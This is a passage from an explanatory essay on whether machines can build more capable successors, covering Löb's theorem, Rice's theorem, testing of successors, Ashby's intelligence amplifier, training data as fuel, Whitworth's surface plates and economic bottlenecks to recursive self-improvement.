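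This matters when a maker that acts only on proof wants to build a successor that does the same, using the same axioms. The maker cannot predict each of the successor's decisions, because the successor is meant to think of things the maker would not. The maker therefore needs a general argument that the successor will do only what it has proved to be good, that whatever it proves is true, and that whatever it does will therefore be good. But the maker cannot prove that whatever the successor proves is true, because the successor's proofs use the maker's own system. Yampolskiy lists this as an obstacle to recursive self-improvement, citing a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. The obstacle affects a Gödel machine whenever the value of a rewrite depends on what the new program will later prove.

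The maker could get round this by giving its successor weaker axioms, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor would have to do the same for its own successor, so, as in Alexander's theorem, each system could completely trust only a weaker one.

Löb's theorem rules out a certain kind of proof, but it does not show that the successor is unreliable or impossible to build. Mathematicians similarly rely on arithmetic every day, even though arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

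Yampolskiy mentions another problem for machines that act on proof, the procrastination paradox. If a machine expects to be able to make an improvement tomorrow and loses nothing by waiting, it has no reason to make the improvement today. The same reasoning applies tomorrow, so the machine may never change. A real machine can easily avoid this, because making a useful change today brings the benefits sooner.

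### Certificates and tests

Proving that one successor is reliable is different from finding a method that can judge any successor. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that no general method can certify artificial general intelligence (AGI). Majumdar defines AGI relative to a range of tasks, how often they occur, a measure of performance and a budget of time and other resources. The argument then applies Rice's theorem, which shows that if some programs' behaviour has a property and others' does not, no method can tell for every program whether its behaviour has that property.

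A chess example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program plays chess well. To find out whether some other program ever finishes, an engineer could write a combined program that first runs that program and then plays good chess. The combined program plays chess only if the other one finishes, so checking it would show whether the other one finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

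Majumdar concludes that recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it relies on AI systems certifying their own generality or that of their successors. Zhang and colleagues, also using Rice's theorem, show that no method can decide for every possible successor whether it meets a given standard. But a maker need not judge every possible successor, because it can reject any design it cannot analyse and choose among the rest. Engineers can likewise prove a particular program correct without a method that works for all programs.

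Majumdar's resource budget also weakens his result. If an agent has to finish each task within a fixed number of steps, and the number of tasks is finite, a checker could in principle run the agent on all of them, though this might take far too much computation in practice. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a check, because it is about programs that may run for ever.

A maker can also test its successor instead of relying on proof. If a candidate succeeds on all 1,000 tasks in a random sample, its maker can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of tasks drawn in the same way. The maker does not have to reason about the candidate's code, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found that recent self-modifying systems replace the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates and tests.

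A test result holds only for similar tasks. Majumdar points out that a small change in the mix of tasks can make an agent fall short. Suppose the standard allows failure on 1 per cent of tasks, and an agent always fails on one unusual type. The agent can meet the standard while that type never comes up, but it falls short once that type makes up 2 per cent of the work. A test of 20 tasks drawn from the new mix would still miss the problem about two times in three.

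Small risks add up over a long chain. If every generation has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing its tests with a serious fault, the chance that this happens at least once in 100 generations is about 63 per cent. Yampolskiy worried about faults that go unnoticed because they have no effect at first, but build up until the system fails. Later tests may catch some of them, and a maker can go back to an earlier version if it has kept one, but testing cannot guarantee that a chain will keep improving. The chain claim requires only that successors be better, whether or not anyone could have proved it beforehand.

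### Does a maker have to understand itself?

Zhang and colleagues also propose a modern counterpart to von Neumann's threshold. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself, generation after generation, only if it is capable of introspection, meaning that it can simulate its own operation, evaluate the result and change its own program accordingly.

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can use a description of itself. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own text. It stores a template of itself as data and has an instruction to fill in the template and print it, much as von Neumann's machine both read and copied its tape. Zhang and colleagues' program uses its self-description to simulate itself for a limited number of steps. They show that, with the right kind of evaluator and proof searcher, the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine.

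Their main argument for the threshold is a proof about systems that can make any chosen change to any part of their own code. Such a system must also be able to make no change and write out its complete code. It cannot store a full copy of itself, because a finite text cannot contain all of itself plus anything else. It must therefore store a description from which it can reconstruct the whole, and machinery for reading that description.

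The proof assumes that nobody gives the system its own code and that the system works out every change for itself. The first assumption need not hold for existing AI systems, because their developers have the code and numerical parameters and could supply them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but say that such a system would not be fully autonomous. The second assumption excludes blind mutation, which is how von Neumann's automata could acquire new abilities.

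The theorem also requires the power to change everything, but a system can improve with far less. A learning program can get better by adjusting some of its parameters while the rest of its code stays fixed. A maker that designs a separate successor may not need any description of itself. The engineers who built Deep Blue, for example, had no blueprint of their own brains. Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models have not been shown to cross the threshold, but they base this on how the models work, not on Kleene's theorem. Even if they are right, people and machines could still design each new system together in a chain of successors.

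## Intelligence as something released, and the comparison with fuel and fire

One explanation of how a successor could surpass its maker is that the maker doesn't have to supply the extra ability. A program is a finite string of bits, and a machine is a finite arrangement of parts. Unless human beings are the most intelligent arrangement that physics allows, more intelligent ones are possible. A maker only has to find and build one, and a search can find things that the searcher could never have thought of.

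This argument also requires that the maker can recognise a good arrangement without being able to think of it, and that the search finishes in a reasonable time. Ashby defended both premises in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the 1956 paper that contains his comparison with the steam engine.

### The stoker and the medieval engineer

Intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so Ashby saw little hope of finding a genius who could solve the hardest problems. He suggested that the Romans faced a similar limit when a job needed great physical strength, and perhaps thought of breeding stronger slaves. The real advance came when engineers turned from muscles to "the powers latent in nature". A workman in 1956 might have a thousand horsepower available, though his own muscles supplied only about a tenth of a horsepower. Ashby remarked that an intelligence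 amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

That figure means very little, because an IQ score compares a person with other people, and a score multiplied by 10,000 does not describe anything. The rest of his argument does not use IQ.

He imagined a critic who says that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer. He compared this critic to a medieval engineer who knew about levers, cogs and pulleys. A lever lets a man lift a heavier stone, but over a shorter distance, so he never gets out more work than he puts in. The engineer might well have concluded that no machine worked by a man could amplify the man's power, even though a stoker shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running.

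The stoker does this in two stages, each of which conserves energy. First he lifts the coal into the furnace. Lifting a kilogram by one metre takes about 10 joules. Then the coal burns, and a kilogram releases about 25 million joules. Even if the engine wastes nine-tenths of that, it delivers 2.5 million joules to the factory, 250,000 times the energy the stoker used to lift the coal. The engineer was right that energy is conserved, but he assumed that the stoker was the only source of energy.

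In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, published the same year, Ashby called this process "supplementation". A crane driver controls a large reservoir of power that somebody else has provided, rather than lifting the load by his own effort. Ashby likened him to a boy who seems strong only because his father does the heavy lifting. A crane therefore does not really amplify anything, though it still makes a real difference to someone with a ship to unload.

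### From energy to selection

To apply this to intelligence, Ashby needed something that a device could take in and give out. He chose selection, meaning picking an acceptable answer from a set of possibilities, and measured it in bits. Choosing one of two options takes one bit, choosing one of four takes two, and each further doubling of the options adds one more.

Producing possibilities is easy. Ashby's example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 characters, 73 binary digits are enough to encode the equation. Air molecules turn left or right when they collide, and an observer could read these turns as binary digits. By Ashby's calculation, the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, and produce each false equation of the same length just as often. A child who doodles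 symbols at random may also write the equation. As she learns mathematics she writes fewer equations, because she stops writing the false ones.

Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve then removes the stones from the soil, so he doesn't have to pick them out one by one. In Ashby's most precise example, he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Deciding to call Green is a one-bit selection. It leads his secretary to find Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits, since 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000.

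The size of this gain depends on what we count. Ashby's choice took only one bit because he already knew which two of the 50,000 subscribers were plumbers he could call. When he gave his secretary the name "Green", he passed on that knowledge, and the name was enough to identify one entry. The people who compiled the directory had already matched the names to the numbers. The secretary's selection was therefore larger than Ashby's one-bit decision, but not larger than that decision, his earlier knowledge and the compilers' work combined.

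Ashby acknowledged this kind of dependence in another example. Rapid changes in the mains voltage threaten a piece of equipment, so its owner chooses a stabiliser from a catalogue of three. Over the next year the stabiliser makes far more selections than the owner did, but only because its manufacturer knew how to design it. He thought this dependence was no more blatant than a crane driver's dependence on a power supply.

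He also considered a thermostat that corrects the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day. Each correction, up or down, is a one-bit selection, so the thermostat makes 36,500 bits of selection in a year. If designing it took 1,000 bits, the amplification is about 36 times after one year and 365 times after ten, though the thermostat would be no more intelligent.

Amplified selection is therefore weak evidence of greater intelligence in a broad sense. In the introduction to the reprint of Ashby's papers, the editor writes that amplifying selection amplifies intelligence only to the extent that the essence of intelligence is selection. A count of bits measures how far a device narrows the possibilities, regardless of how hard the narrowing was. That count is still enough to answer Ashby's critic, who claimed that a device could never select more than its designer did in making it.

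### A random source with a criterion

Ashby proposed a device in which one part produces possibilities at random and another accepts or rejects them according to a criterion. He imagined people asking for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. They would not need to know how to organise it. Like the Homeostat, the machine would keep trying arrangements until all three conditions held.

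Ashby compared this with an engineer who wants to raise ore from the bottom of a mine. The engineer finds a system that changes on its own, such as hot steam, which expands, and connects it to the ore so that the change lifts the load. The designer of an intelligence amplifier similarly sets up a machine so that it solves a problem by settling down, and then lets it run.

Ashby proved that if such a machine settles permanently, it settles on a state that meets the criterion. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will settle, which it cannot do if no state meets the criterion. Ashby relied on a general tendency of systems to move towards equilibrium. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, calls a similar claim in another of Ashby's books an overstatement. Some chaotic systems pass through nearly all their possible states and never settle.

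The criterion can also admit unwanted solutions. A government could meet all three of Ashby's conditions by conscripting the unemployed, redefining violent crime and printing money until £500 bought only a loaf of bread. To exclude such solutions, people would have to add more conditions, and they would have to do more of the selection themselves with each one. The machine helps them only as long as stating what they want is easier than finding it.

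Even a well-chosen criterion may be hard to apply. A mathematician can check a proof line by line even if she would never have discovered it. But to check whether a forty-year economic plan is wise, she would have to wait forty years or already be a good judge of such plans.

### How long the search takes

Most combinations are useless, so a random search may take far too long. Ashby supposed that an answer has 1,000 components and that each could take any of 100 values, which gives 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or a 1 followed by 2,000 zeros. Testing one combination per second would take about 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years. Testing a million every microsecond would reduce this to about 3 × 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years, which makes no practical difference.

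If the machine can choose each component separately, it needs at most 100 trials for each, or 100,000 in all. At one a second, this takes a little over a day. Similarly, a combination lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 trials.

In the best case, every test rules out half of the remaining combinations. The machine then needs only about 6,644 tests, the number of binary digits needed to write down the answer, and could finish in under two hours. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* applies this method to finding one particular atom in the visible universe. Ashby assumed there were about 10⁷³ atoms and calculated that a searcher who could ask each second which half contained the right one would find it in just over four minutes. But the searcher depends on someone who can always answer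 correctly, and that person must already know where the atom is.

Real searches fall between these extremes. Ashby thought that many practical problems would be separable, at least for a while, because most things in the world do not affect most other things. Turning a page of a book, for example, does not change the lights in the room. He also expected searchers to use models, as the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams did when they worked out Neptune's position on paper instead of scanning the whole sky.

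An intelligent machine is probably not separable as the lock is, because the value of one part depends on the others. But finding a good design need not be as hard as trying every combination. The usual method of training a neural network calculates whether a small increase in each adjustable number would improve or worsen the network's score, then adjusts all the numbers together. There may be billions of these numbers, yet engineers have used this method to build systems that play games and translate languages. Ashby was therefore right that the number of combinations does not by itself make a search hopeless. The method still needs a score to improve, and small changes have to lead towards the better design.

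### What corresponds to the coal

The stoker's extra energy comes from the coal. An intelligence amplifier might similarly draw on selection that people have already done and stored. A mathematician may spend a year finding a proof that a student can read in an hour. The student gets the result without repeating the failed attempts, much as the stoker uses sunlight that plants captured millions of years ago. Libraries, computer programs and the telephone directory all store selection in this way.

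Even if this were the only fuel, a machine could still surpass the people who filled the store. No one person has read more than a tiny part of it, so a machine that learned from all of it could combine ideas that no single author had together. Learning from a text can also take more reasoning than writing it did. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a reader who tries to predict the murderer's name in a detective story. The reader has to reason from the clues to the murderer, but the author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards.

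They tested a simple version of this. A program generated sequences of eight symbols, each from a table of the probabilities that one symbol would follow another. They then trained a language model on the sequences but gave it only part of each table. The model learned to use the probabilities it was given and to work out the missing ones from the sequence. The generating program contained no procedure for working out missing probabilities.

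The other possible source is new search. Randomness is easy to produce, but every trial takes computing time and electricity, so the fuel here is partly literal. AlphaZero gained its skill this way, by playing games against itself. New search is not limited to what people have already found, but it needs a reliable criterion for telling better results from worse ones. Without one, more computation only produces more random arrangements, as the motion of air molecules does.

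Stored selection also differs from coal because using it does not destroy it. Burning coal leaves only ash and gases that will not burn again, but a thousand machines can learn from the same textbook, and what they discover can go into the next edition.

### Training data as fossil fuel

Sutskever himself called data "the fossil fuel of AI" at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, saying it was "created somehow and now we use it", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He was talking about pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. He argued that computing power kept growing but there was only one internet, so "pre-training as we know it" would end.

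Sutskever thought that the existing data could still take AI further, according to the report of his talk that Low (2024) reprinted. Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* adds that he expected future systems to reason and act more independently, and that he looked to biological evolution for signs that researchers might find a different way forward.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) had already estimated, in *Will we run out of data?*, that people had written about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable public text, after allowing for quality and repeated use. They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. An earlier version of their forecast had put the end of high-quality text in 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that much had changed since then, including new techniques that let developers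 get more out of the same text, sometimes by training on it several times. The amount of fuel that text provided therefore depended partly on how developers trained their models. Elon Musk was more pessimistic, claiming that developers had already run out of human data in 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data (data generated by AI systems) can fully make up for a shortage of human data in pre-training. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the resulting models end up no better than those trained on human data alone. Synthetic data works better in post-training, when developers refine a model for particular tasks or train it to reason. Developers have also made progress by removing duplicates and poor material from training data. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, did this carefully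 and got competitive results with far fewer tokens than other leading models used.

The report also cites an estimate that AI systems had written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. It is not yet clear whether this text is more like fuel or ash. Some experiments found that models deteriorate when synthetic data replaces human data, but later experiments avoided this by keeping the human data alongside the synthetic data. Data Stewards, commenting on the report, warned that AI might be "running on finite fuel". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* argues that "running out" is the wrong way to think about what is happening, though OpenMined has an interest in wider access to data.

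This suggests that Sutskever's comparison fits pre-training on public text fairly well. It fits AI as a whole less well, because developers can get more from the data they have and new search can produce data that people never wrote. How far such data can replace text written by people depends on how many important tasks have answers that a machine can check.

### Measuring the fuel before burning it

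A count of tokens does not show how much a learner will gain from each one, just as the weight of a pile of coal does not show how much heat each tonne will release. An engineer can find the heat by burning a gram of the coal in a sealed container, measuring how much it warms the surrounding water, and multiplying by the number of grams. This works because one gram of well-mixed coal is much like the next, and complete burning to the same products releases the same energy in any furnace.

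The nearest equivalent for data is epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure proposed by Finzi and colleagues. They estimate it by training models and recording how their errors fall. For equal amounts of data, English text from the web had the most epiplexity, followed by records of chess games and then small photographs. More than 99 per cent of the information in the photographs was unpredictable detail.

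They also derived a limit on what a fixed body of data can provide when computing power is no longer scarce. It applies to data for which prediction errors fall in a regular way as training continues:

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1 − β)

Here S is the epiplexity, D is the number of tokens, and β and D₀ are constants that describe how quickly a model learns from that kind of data. If β is 0.3, doubling the data multiplies S by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. More data always brings more structure, but the amount of structure less than doubles each time the data doubles.

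Epiplexity is a real advance on counting tokens, but it depends on the learner, whereas the energy in coal does not depend on the furnace or on what its operator knows. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict the patterns that a simple rule produces in a row of cells. As the models used more computing power, they at first found more structure. Beyond a certain point, simulating the rule step by step worked better, and the measured structure fell sharply because the rule is very short. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated market data, whose epiplexity can collapse if the learner already has the simulator's code.

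The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained one model on chess games written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. The model trained on it was equally good at chess puzzles and much better at judging which side had the advantage.

It is also hard to tell from a rule how much learnable structure it will produce. In a comparison of three equally short rules for updating rows of cells, a model given the same computing power for each quickly learned everything about the first and could learn almost nothing about the second. Only the third produced a lot of structure to learn.

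Burning a gram of fuel shows how much energy the rest can release, but there is no comparable test for a search for new kinds of machine. Developers can measure how a known type of system improves with more computation and extend the curve a little way, but they cannot sample machines that nobody has found yet.

### Ignition, burning and explosion

A match can light a bonfire that releases millions of times more energy than the match did. The one-step claim likewise needs only a small cause that sets off a large effect. But a match held to a damp log may char one corner and go out. A fire lasts only if each burning part heats the next enough to ignite it, just as the chain claim requires each maker to be able to produce another maker.

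The comparison is not exact, because a spreading fire usually produces more of the same flame, like a machine that copies itself, whereas each maker in the chain claim has to produce something better. Lighting a coal fire is a closer comparison. A match will rarely light a lump of coal, but it will light paper, the paper will light sticks, and the sticks will light the coal. Each stage ignites something that the stage before could not. If the next fuel needs more heat than the present fire can supply, the sequence stops, however much of that fuel there is.

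A chain also does not have to accelerate. A candle burns at almost the same rate for hours, while a mixture of gas and air explodes because the heat of the reaction speeds up the reaction. A faster reaction does not necessarily release more energy. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4 million joules, roughly a sixth as much as a kilogram of coal burning in air. So evidence that machine intelligence was growing explosively would not show that it would go very far, and a slow process might eventually go further.

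The physicist David Deutsch used the image of an explosion to make a much more optimistic claim. In a passage from his 2011 book, reproduced in Goodreads' *The Beginning of Infinity Quotes*, he describes countless environments across the universe that do nothing, or pile up evidence nobody reads, "like an explosive awaiting a spark". According to the reading notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, he believed that almost any environment could produce an endless stream of knowledge if suitably primed. Deutsch was describing the spread of knowledge, not machines that build more intelligent machines. If he is right, a chain of successors will never run out of things to learn, but it could still end because no maker in the chain can find a better design for a learner.

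Every fire ends when it runs out of fuel, and Ashby's comparison is least useful for judging how much fuel there is. The stoker disproves the medieval engineer's supposed law that a machine can give out no more than a person puts in, but his success does not refute a surveyor who says that a particular coal seam elsewhere is thin, which is a claim about quantity. Someone who accepts all of Ashby's reasoning can still think that the best possible minds are only slightly better than human ones, or that they are far better but too hard to find. Ashby's own figures allow for either view, since the same problem takes a little over a day on one assumption and longer than the age of the universe on the other.

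## Tools that make better tools

Cranes and calculators outdo the people who build them, but a crane cannot build a better crane, so these examples support only the weakest version of the one-step claim. The argument is stronger when people use tools to make better tools. Modern workshop machines can cut metal to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, yet they descend from tools that smiths made by hand and judged by eye. Workers must therefore have repeatedly used poor tools to make better ones. This is puzzling, because a machine tool tends to copy its own faults. A planing machine, for example, slides metal past a blade along guides, and if the guides sag, the finished surface will too. Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth* quotes an 1840 paper in which Whitworth, an English toolmaker, warned that lathes and planing machines were "continually reproducing surfaces similar to their own".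 If every machine also added a small fault, tools would get worse with each generation.

### Three rough plates

Engineers check whether a surface is flat by comparing it with a surface plate, a block of metal they already know is flat. Nobody could have checked the first accurate plate this way, because there was nothing to compare it with.

Whitworth's solution began with two plates as flat as a planing machine could make them. He spread a thin layer of colouring on one and rubbed the other against it. The colour came off wherever the plates touched. He scraped away these high spots and repeated the process until the colour spread evenly.

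But two plates can fit together perfectly without being flat, if one is slightly domed and the other has a matching hollow. *Finishing Of Surface Plates* explains that the older method of grinding two plates together generally makes the upper plate convex and the lower one concave, because the lower plate bears the weight of the upper.

Whitworth therefore added a third plate. Suppose plate A has a dome that rises 4 thousandths of an inch in the middle, and the worker does not know this.

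1. He scrapes plate B until it fits A. B now has a hollow 4 thousandths deep.
2. He scrapes plate C until it fits B. C now has a dome of 4 thousandths, just like A.
3. He puts A and C together. The two domes touch only in the middle and leave a gap of 8 thousandths at the edges, so the colour shows that something is wrong.
4. He scrapes the middles of A and C until they fit. Ideally he would take 4 thousandths off each, which would make both flat. Suppose he takes 5 off A and 3 off C. A now has a hollow of 1 thousandth, and C has a dome of 1 thousandth.
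5. He scrapes B to fit A, which gives B a dome of 1 thousandth. When he tries B against C, two domes meet again, but they are a quarter of their earlier height.

He repeats this until all three pairs fit. A little algebra shows why the plates must then be free of domes and hollows. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights of the three middles, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit when their heights add up to zero:

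a + b = 0, b + c = 0, a + c = 0

The first two equations make *a* equal to *c*. The third then makes 2*a* equal to zero, so all three heights are zero. With only two plates, only the first equation applies, so *a* can be any number as long as *b* is its opposite.

The algebra leaves out one kind of error. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* describes three plates with the same saddle shape. If each has two high corners diagonally opposite each other and two low ones, the high corners meet the low corners when the worker turns one plate over and lays it on another. Every pair then fits, although none of the plates is flat. The worker can reveal the error by rotating one plate 90 degrees, so that high corners meet high corners and the colour comes off in patches again.

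Whitworth was probably not the first to use three plates. Grace's Guide notes claims that an earlier version of the method used grinding, and reprints an obituary saying that others had already proposed the true plane. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* describes him as following Henry Maudslay, whose London workshop he had joined in 1825. The method produces a flat surface without needing an existing one as a reference. A worker can then use the finished plates to correct the guides of a planing machine, which will cut flatter surfaces than the machine that helped make the plates.

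Screws improved in a similar way. *The Whitworth Three Plates Method* (Weinhoffer, 2017) credits Maudslay with the first machine that could cut standard screw threads. In a screw-cutting lathe, a long master screw moves the cutting tool along a turning metal rod. If gears make the rod turn twice for each turn of the master screw, a master with 10 threads to the inch will cut a screw with 20. The lathe copies errors in the master, but a long nut that rests on many threads at once partly averages out the faults of individual threads. The new screw can then be more even than the master and replace it. Averaging does not help if every thread is too wide by the same amount, so someone has to detect that error another way.

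### Finding errors without a better standard

Whitworth's method is one of many. *Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys techniques for measuring a part's features accurately without comparing the part with an object that someone else has calibrated.

A bricklayer uses one of the simplest reversal techniques when he checks a wall with a spirit level that may be faulty. Suppose the level shows that the wall slopes down to the left by 3 millimetres per metre. He turns the level end for end, and it now shows a slope of 1 millimetre per metre in the same direction. The wall has not moved, so the level's error must have increased one reading and reduced the other by the same amount. The true slope is the average of the two readings, 2 millimetres per metre, and the error is half the difference, 1 millimetre per metre. Scott Smith, a professor of mechanical engineering, says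 that in all such techniques the reversal changes the sign of the error but not the sign of the measurement.

It also helps if people can detect errors too small for them to avoid. According to the obituary in Grace's Guide, a good workman of Whitworth's time did well to make a shaft accurate to 1/32 of an inch, about the smallest difference the eye could see. But even a child could feel which of two cylinders fitted more loosely into a hole when their widths differed by 1/5,000 of an inch. Whitworth then built a measuring machine whose screw had 20 threads to the inch and whose wheel had 500 divisions. Turning the wheel by one division moved a metal surface by 1/10,000 of an inch, enough to change whether the machine gripped a steel bar or let it drop.

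A maker can therefore exceed its own standard if it can find errors in its product without a better one to compare it with, and can correct them without adding larger ones. The check must also be able to reveal every kind of error that matters, which is why the worker has to rotate the plates.

Some properties cannot be checked by comparing products with one another. Three metal bars may match perfectly without being a yard long, because a yard is whatever length people have agreed on. Whitworth faced the same limit when he proposed a standard system of screw threads in 1841. He could not determine a standard thread by scraping, so he collected bolts from workshops throughout England and based his system on their average dimensions.

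### Proofs, programs and games

Intellectual work best meets this condition when a simple procedure can find its mistakes more easily than anyone could produce the work. For example, a proof checker is a program that confirms each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. However, it cannot check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. If a mathematician defines a type of object so badly that no such object can exist, any statement about all objects of that type is true, and a machine can easily prove it.

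Tests of computer programs work in a similar way. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a million names faster than any existing one. To check its output, she only has to confirm that each name comes alphabetically after the one before it and that no names are missing or added, and she can measure its speed with a clock. But if all her test names are English, a program that misplaces accented letters will pass. She could run two programs on a wider range of names, and any difference between their outputs would show that at least one of them was wrong. If their programmers had learned from the same faulty textbook, both programs might make the same mistake and produce matching outputs, much as saddle-shaped plates fit together.

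Games have a clear result, but a small improvement takes many games to detect. Suppose a new version of a program beats the old one 51 per cent of the time, ignoring draws. In a match of 100 games, luck typically shifts the score by about 5 percentage points, which hides a one-point advantage. Over 10,000 games, luck shifts the score by only about half a point, so the advantage starts to show. A computer can play that many games against itself, although two copies with the same weakness may never expose it.

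Vinding accepts that this kind of learning is promising, but describes it as resource-intensive trial and error with "readily accessible feedback". He doubts that it can bring machines much closer to the full range of human abilities, and thinks people exaggerate what it has achieved. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72. One of Stockfish's developers objected that his program was a year-old version and was not running on the best hardware. Going unbeaten is still a strong result, and AlphaZero's makers did not need a better chess player to train it.

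It is much less clear that research judgement meets the condition. A research director who makes one major decision every two years about which line of work to pursue will make 20 in a forty-year career. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, and chance alone would make her right half the time, it would take about 100 decisions, or 200 years, to distinguish her skill from luck with reasonable confidence. She also rarely learns what would have happened if she had chosen differently. Her colleagues can review her decisions, but if they share her assumptions, their agreement is weak evidence that she is right.

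Some of this judgement breaks down into smaller parts. A researcher can predict the result of an experiment before running it, and if each experiment takes an hour, she can test hundreds of predictions in a year. A machine could do the same. Yet a researcher who predicts next week's results well may still pick the wrong problem to spend ten years on. Long-term plans are also harder to learn from, because the world changes before the results arrive, so a plan that worked in one decade may fail in the next.

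A successor could become far better than its maker at work that can be reliably checked, but still inherit its maker's errors in other work. AI developers already train systems on tasks with checkable answers, but this doesn't establish how far the resulting skill carries over to other tasks.

### The economy as the thing that improves

Vinding draws a different lesson from the history of tools. Because each new tool depends on so many existing ones, he thinks improvement happens across the whole economy, including people, factories, power stations and software. He even calls cognitive abilities tools, and thinks it is "tools all the way down". On this view, there is no single ingredient called intelligence whose improvement would improve everything else.

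Vinding takes his main example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who wrote in 2010 that the chip maker Intel was already a self-improving superintelligence. Its teams of engineers used computers to design faster chips, then used faster computers built with those chips to design the next ones. Naam observed that this had not led to runaway growth. Intel and Google were still growing, but their percentage growth had slowed as they got larger.

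Vinding argues that speeding up one part of such a system moves the bottleneck elsewhere. If a million times as many agents worked on better software, the supply of hardware and energy would soon hold them back. He also imagines everyone waking up with an IQ of 200. At first, their cars would go no faster and they would have no more energy available. They might then design better machines, but he says that most machines that use or harvest energy already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. A machine at 15 per cent of that maximum can double its efficiency only twice, and one at 40 per cent only once.

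Suppose engineers take 12 months to design a new chip and the factory takes another 12 to produce and test it. A machine that worked a thousand times as fast would finish the design in under nine hours, but the factory would still need its 12 months. Even an instant design would only double the speed of the whole process.

This is an objection to the acceleration claim, not to the one-step claim or the chain claim, since an economy whose tools keep building better tools is a long chain of improvement. Vinding also accepts that the world economy's growth rate has risen sharply in the past. He is sceptical about another rise because growth has been fairly stable, and has even declined slightly, during decades when computing power grew exponentially.

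Intel's slower growth, which Naam cites as evidence, does not show that each generation of chips helped less with designing the next. A company's sales may grow more slowly because most of its possible customers already own its products, even while the products keep improving at the same rate.

Whitworth's workshop also shows that one part of an economy can sometimes improve greatly without the rest improving first. He needed iron, colouring, a scraper and a lot of patience, and his workmen came to work routinely to an accuracy that had been out of reach. The effect on the wider economy took much longer, because other firms had to buy new machines and learn to use them.

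### A tool that does the designing

The main reply to Vinding is that all earlier tools left the human brains in the process unchanged. Intel's computers became faster and its software better, but its engineers' brains did not improve from one chip to the next. An AI system that designs its successor would replace those brains with something that does improve. Muehlhauser and Salamon say, in a passage that Vinding quotes, that such a machine "improves the intelligence that does the improving".

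K. Eric Drexler proposed an early version of this idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He expected engineers' design software to take over more and more of the work, until it could produce new designs without human help. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*, which quotes Good's argument about designing machines, also treats human ability as the limit. Vinge thought that without superhuman intelligence, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

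The strength of this reply depends on how much the human designers slowed the process. In the chip example, suppose that 3 of the 12 months of design go to decisions that only people can make. Better software may eventually cut the other 9 months to almost nothing, but the total can't fall below 15 months, because the factory still takes 12. A machine that also makes the decisions can bring the total down to 12, which saves only 3 more months.

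The result is very different for a product that needs no factory. Suppose a team spends 50 weeks designing a program and 2 weeks testing it on computers it already has. If a machine makes the design time negligible, a new program takes 2 weeks instead of 52, which is 26 times as fast. Vinding's bottleneck still exists, but programs can improve a great deal before they reach it. The reply therefore works much better for successors that are new software than for those that need new chips or power stations. AI research needs both software and hardware, and estimates of which will hold it back vary widely.

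A designing machine could also work on the remaining delays. It might find a quicker way to test chips, or a program that gets more out of old ones. Vinding would answer that some delays depend on physical processes that nobody can avoid by thinking harder. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a metal part will last ten years may have no reliable way to find out sooner. Better designers can shorten many such delays, but not all of them.

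Taking people out of the process may also let errors go unnoticed. An Intel engineer who saw that a simulation had given an absurd answer could correct it before the mistake reached the next chip. A machine that designs its successor alone must detect such mistakes itself, or it will pass them on to a successor that is no better at finding them.

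## Human evolution as evidence for and against

Evolution has no intelligence, unlike the makers in Whitworth's workshop and at Intel, yet it produced human beings. People on both sides of the dispute cite this history to rebut different opponents.

Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec cited human evolution against those who doubt that people can build an intelligent machine, since even a mindless process produced human minds. Sceptics about an intelligence explosion argue that the human mind came from slow selection in large populations, without a designer, and that people have still not redesigned their own brains despite ever better tools. Much of the sceptics' argument comes from Chollet, who held that people's growing abilities lie mainly in their shared tools.

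### Minds from a mindless process

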